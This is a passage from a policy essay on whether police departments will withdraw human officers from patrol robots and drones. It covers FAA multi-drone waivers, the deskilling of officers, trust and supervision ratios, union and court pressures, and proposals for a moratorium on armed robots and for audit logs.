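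The ratio of officers to robots can change quickly, as police drones already show. In September 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, allowed one Las Vegas police pilot to fly up to four drones at once. DroneXL (2026) reports that 12 more public safety agencies, including the New York and San Francisco police, had received similar approval by late March 2026. Player and Stoltz (2026), in *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*, call staffing the "number one hurdle" for growing drone programmes. They work for Skydio, which makes the drones, so they have an interest in making this claim, but the police staffing figures support it.

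Private security has gone further. One company has permission for one pilot to fly up to six drones at once, according to Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver Allowing One Pilot to Fly Up to Six*. The company says this can support at least 18 installed drone systems.

A pilot flying four drones may be handling fewer than four incidents, because the pilot may send one drone to replace another that is low on battery, which the software then flies home. But the pilot can also send a second drone to a new emergency before the first has finished. Skydio's screen shows video from all of them, and with one click the pilot can take manual control of any drone or pause the whole fleet.

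The FAA's main concern is whether one pilot can supervise several aircraft safely, not whether the pilot can also watch several arrests. If an officer hits a handcuffed man while the pilot is using another drone to follow a burglar across town, the drone at the arrest may record it, but nobody tells the officer to stop. Assigning one operator to several machines therefore weakens the check on officers as well as the check on robots.

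This evidence is indirect because the drones carry cameras and their pilots worked at a distance from the start. No department in these programmes has removed a human partner from an armed robot.

### The rule that Sinclair expected to lapse

Sinclair based part of his case for a partner on the federal rule that kept police drones within their operator's sight. He expected the rule to lapse, and for many departments it has. EFF, a digital-rights organisation, reports that by February 2026 more than 1,000 public safety agencies had obtained waivers since the FAA simplified the process in April 2025, more than in the previous seven years combined. The FAA's *Eyes in the Sky* explains that police can now fly drones further and without many visual observers.

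Some agencies with waivers have not yet started a programme, and pilots without a waiver must still normally keep their drones in sight. But unlike Sinclair's partner rule, which was only a proposal, the line-of-sight rule was already in force.

### Skill, trust and speed

In *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police*, Joh argues that officers will lose skills as machines take over their work. She compares them to a metalworker who used to file parts by hand, then becomes a machine operator and gradually loses the knowledge the craft required. Software already helps police decide which places and people look suspicious, and Joh considers this judgment perhaps the skill most associated with policing.

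An officer who has let software make that judgement for five years will find it harder to notice when the software is wrong. This makes her less useful as a check on the robot and gives her department less reason to keep paying her to work with it. Joh expects that some small agencies will keep only a core of officers and administrators as "systems operators". More than half of local American police departments already have fewer than ten officers.

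This is a prediction, and Joh acknowledges that automation could instead free officers to spend more time with the public. She doubts it, because much of that contact happens during the dull tasks that machines would take over. A department could slow the loss of skill by having officers work some shifts without a robot, though it would need enough officers.

Growing trust may also loosen the officer's control. Sinclair cites David Bruemmer, a researcher at the Idaho National Laboratory, who expects a robot's "leash" to depend more on its human teammate's experience and trust than on any ideal of keeping humans in the loop. Bruemmer defines trust as knowing accurately what the robot can do, and by that definition it is reasonable to give a reliable robot more freedom.

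People can start to trust a robot long before they have enough evidence. If a robot completes 300 patrols without wrongly using force, its true error rate could still be about one patrol in 100. In a fleet of 20 robots that each patrol once a day, that rate would mean a wrongful use of force about every five days. Most patrols also never test the robot's judgement about force, so the record is even weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

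Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, observe that people who distrust a robot intervene much sooner. Trust can therefore affect staffing. If a supervisor comes to trust her robots and leaves each one alone for nine minutes instead of four, and each intervention still takes a minute, her apparent fan-out (the number of robots she can supervise at once) rises from five to ten, even if the robots have not improved.

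A robot may also act too fast for its human partner to supervise. Joh cites military researchers who found that operators of complex machines may be unable to perceive everything the machine does, react as quickly, or tell whether it is making a mistake. A department could argue that such a partner costs money without making anyone safer. In the earlier invented example, the partner prevented 40 wrongful uses of force by an unreliable robot but only three by a more accurate one. Since her salary would be the same, preventing each one would cost about 13 times as much with the more accurate robot.

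Slowing the robot down would often be better than withdrawing its human partner. Olsen and Goodrich note that a robot can be left alone for longer if it is slowed down, although it may then do its job badly. An expendable robot can usually wait for a human, but some emergencies would still need an officer close by.

### What may keep officers beside robots

Police unions have good reason to resist robots that replace their members. American labour law requires private employers to bargain over technology that changes working conditions, and Joh expects police unions to make similar arguments. Unions in Massachusetts objected to GPS trackers on patrol cars, and unions there and in Chicago went to court over body cameras. This history suggests that a union might fight both to keep the officer beside the robot and to stop the robot from recording her. If it won both fights, the officer would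 still work with the robot, but the department could not use the robot's recordings to hold her accountable.

Courts may also give departments a reason to keep experienced officers. Joh explains that American judges defer to police because of their training and experience. In *Terry v. Ohio*, the 1968 case that allowed officers to stop and frisk people on reasonable suspicion, the Supreme Court mentioned that the officer had 30 years' experience. A department that lets a robot decide who is suspicious may lose that deference, though it might try to preserve it by merely having an officer repeat the robot's conclusion in her own words. Strict liability for autonomous robots would also encourage departments to keep a human involved, even if that person only presses an approval button.

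Public distrust is likely to delay the human partner's withdrawal more than prevent it. Singh thinks that people will trust humanoid robots more if departments "initially" pair them with officers. Elliott reports in *'Robocops' could patrol Britain's streets within three years, police experts say* that a Chinese project has sent humanoid robots out with human officers to gauge public reaction. Ivan Sun, a criminologist quoted there, expects robots to be on full patrols in China within three to five years. The City of New York promised that an officer would accompany its subway robot for the length of the trial. In each case the officer helps introduce the robot, so the reason for keeping the officer weakens as the public accepts the robot.

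Technical failure protects officers' jobs more reliably, but it also ends the pairing, because the department gets rid of the robot. San Antonio's airport tested a Knightscope robot for a month in 2024. The robot had trouble finding its way around and responded slowly to door alarms, 404 Media reports, so the airport turned down a $21,000 one-year lease. Police in Dublin, Ohio, have also stopped using their K5, according to hi-tech.ua's *The Ohio State Police decommissioned its K5 robot. It proved useless*. The human partner is most at risk of being withdrawn when the robot works well enough to patrol alone but still makes occasional serious mistakes.

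### Rules that could keep the partner in place

The simplest rule would be a law requiring one human partner for every robot that can use force. Legislators could let one operator supervise several robots while they travel or watch an empty street, but require a dedicated operator as soon as a robot confronts somebody. The rule would have to come from outside the department, because a police chief who can set the ratio can also change it when the budget is tight. It also couldn't include an exception for staff shortages, because 87% of agencies are short of staff and the exception would apply almost everywhere.

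An officer listed as the robot's partner may actually be sitting in the car. Engineers could lock the robot's weapon unless she is nearby, for example by having the robot detect a device she wears. Unlocking the weapon would then prove that she was close, but not that she was paying attention. The lock would also disarm the robot if she had to run for help, which seems acceptable as long as the robot could still film and act as a shield.

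Policing Project's *Force* instead recommends a moratorium on robots using force against people. Police could not arm a robot for use against a person, use one in a way likely to injure somebody, or threaten anyone with it. The ban would also cover less-lethal weapons. The organisation argues that oversight and liability for police are currently too weak and that researchers know too little about the effects of armed robots. It suggests that the moratorium could last until a task force has studied these problems and considered legal changes, including an end to immunity for reckless or negligent conduct that leads to injury.

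A moratorium on armed robots would make the human partner's absence much less dangerous, though it would not keep her on patrol. It should also be easier to sustain than a fixed ratio of officers to robots, which costs departments money every hour. Few departments have armed robots, so most would give up nothing they already use.

The Policing Project would also forbid robots from intentionally touching people without consent or obstructing their movement, with narrow exceptions for rescues and hazards. These limits would rule out part of the mutual check. A robot could report an officer who was beating a man in handcuffs, but it probably couldn't move between them. That restriction is reasonable for now, because software might badly misjudge a lawful arrest.

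For robots that only patrol, Policing Project's *Accountability* recommends that human operators decide where the robots go and how they interact with people, and that an audit log automatically record every command. The software could still steer around obstacles. The recommendation neither requires the operator to be at the scene nor limits how many robots each operator controls, so one person at a desk could run ten robots and still comply.

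Another of its rules might limit the number in practice. Only human operators could hold conversations through a robot, and they would have to give their name and agency first. If residents stop each robot every nine minutes and talk for three, the formula gives four robots per operator instead of ten. The department could avoid this by discouraging people from talking to its robots, but that would undermine the community policing that Sinclair wanted partners to protect.

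Audit logs would at least make the partner's withdrawal visible. If they included the operator's name and the time of each command, an auditor could work out how many robots each person was running and how long each robot went without attention. The Policing Project wants officials such as state attorneys general or inspectors general to conduct routine audits, and either an independent body or the people harmed to be able to enforce the rules. It also wants manufacturers to be able to disable robots that police use unlawfully. A manufacturer may be slow to disable a paying customer's robots, so this would work better if a regulator could order it to.

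The logs and video also need to be stored where the department can't alter them. This matters more once the human partner is gone, because the only human witness may be the person the robot confronted. EFF reports that many cities publish the path and purpose of each drone flight, often in real time, and that California requires police to report annually on their drone use. Cities could also publish how many drones the pilot was flying at the time, which would cost almost nothing and reveal little about anyone under investigation.

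Storing video outside the police increases the risk to privacy. EFF describes a recent leak of San Francisco police drone footage, which showed that drones had filmed innocent people for minutes without their knowledge. A second copy held by an outside body could also be stolen. The outside body could reduce the risk by deleting routine footage quickly and keeping only the logs and the recordings of force, arrests and complaints.
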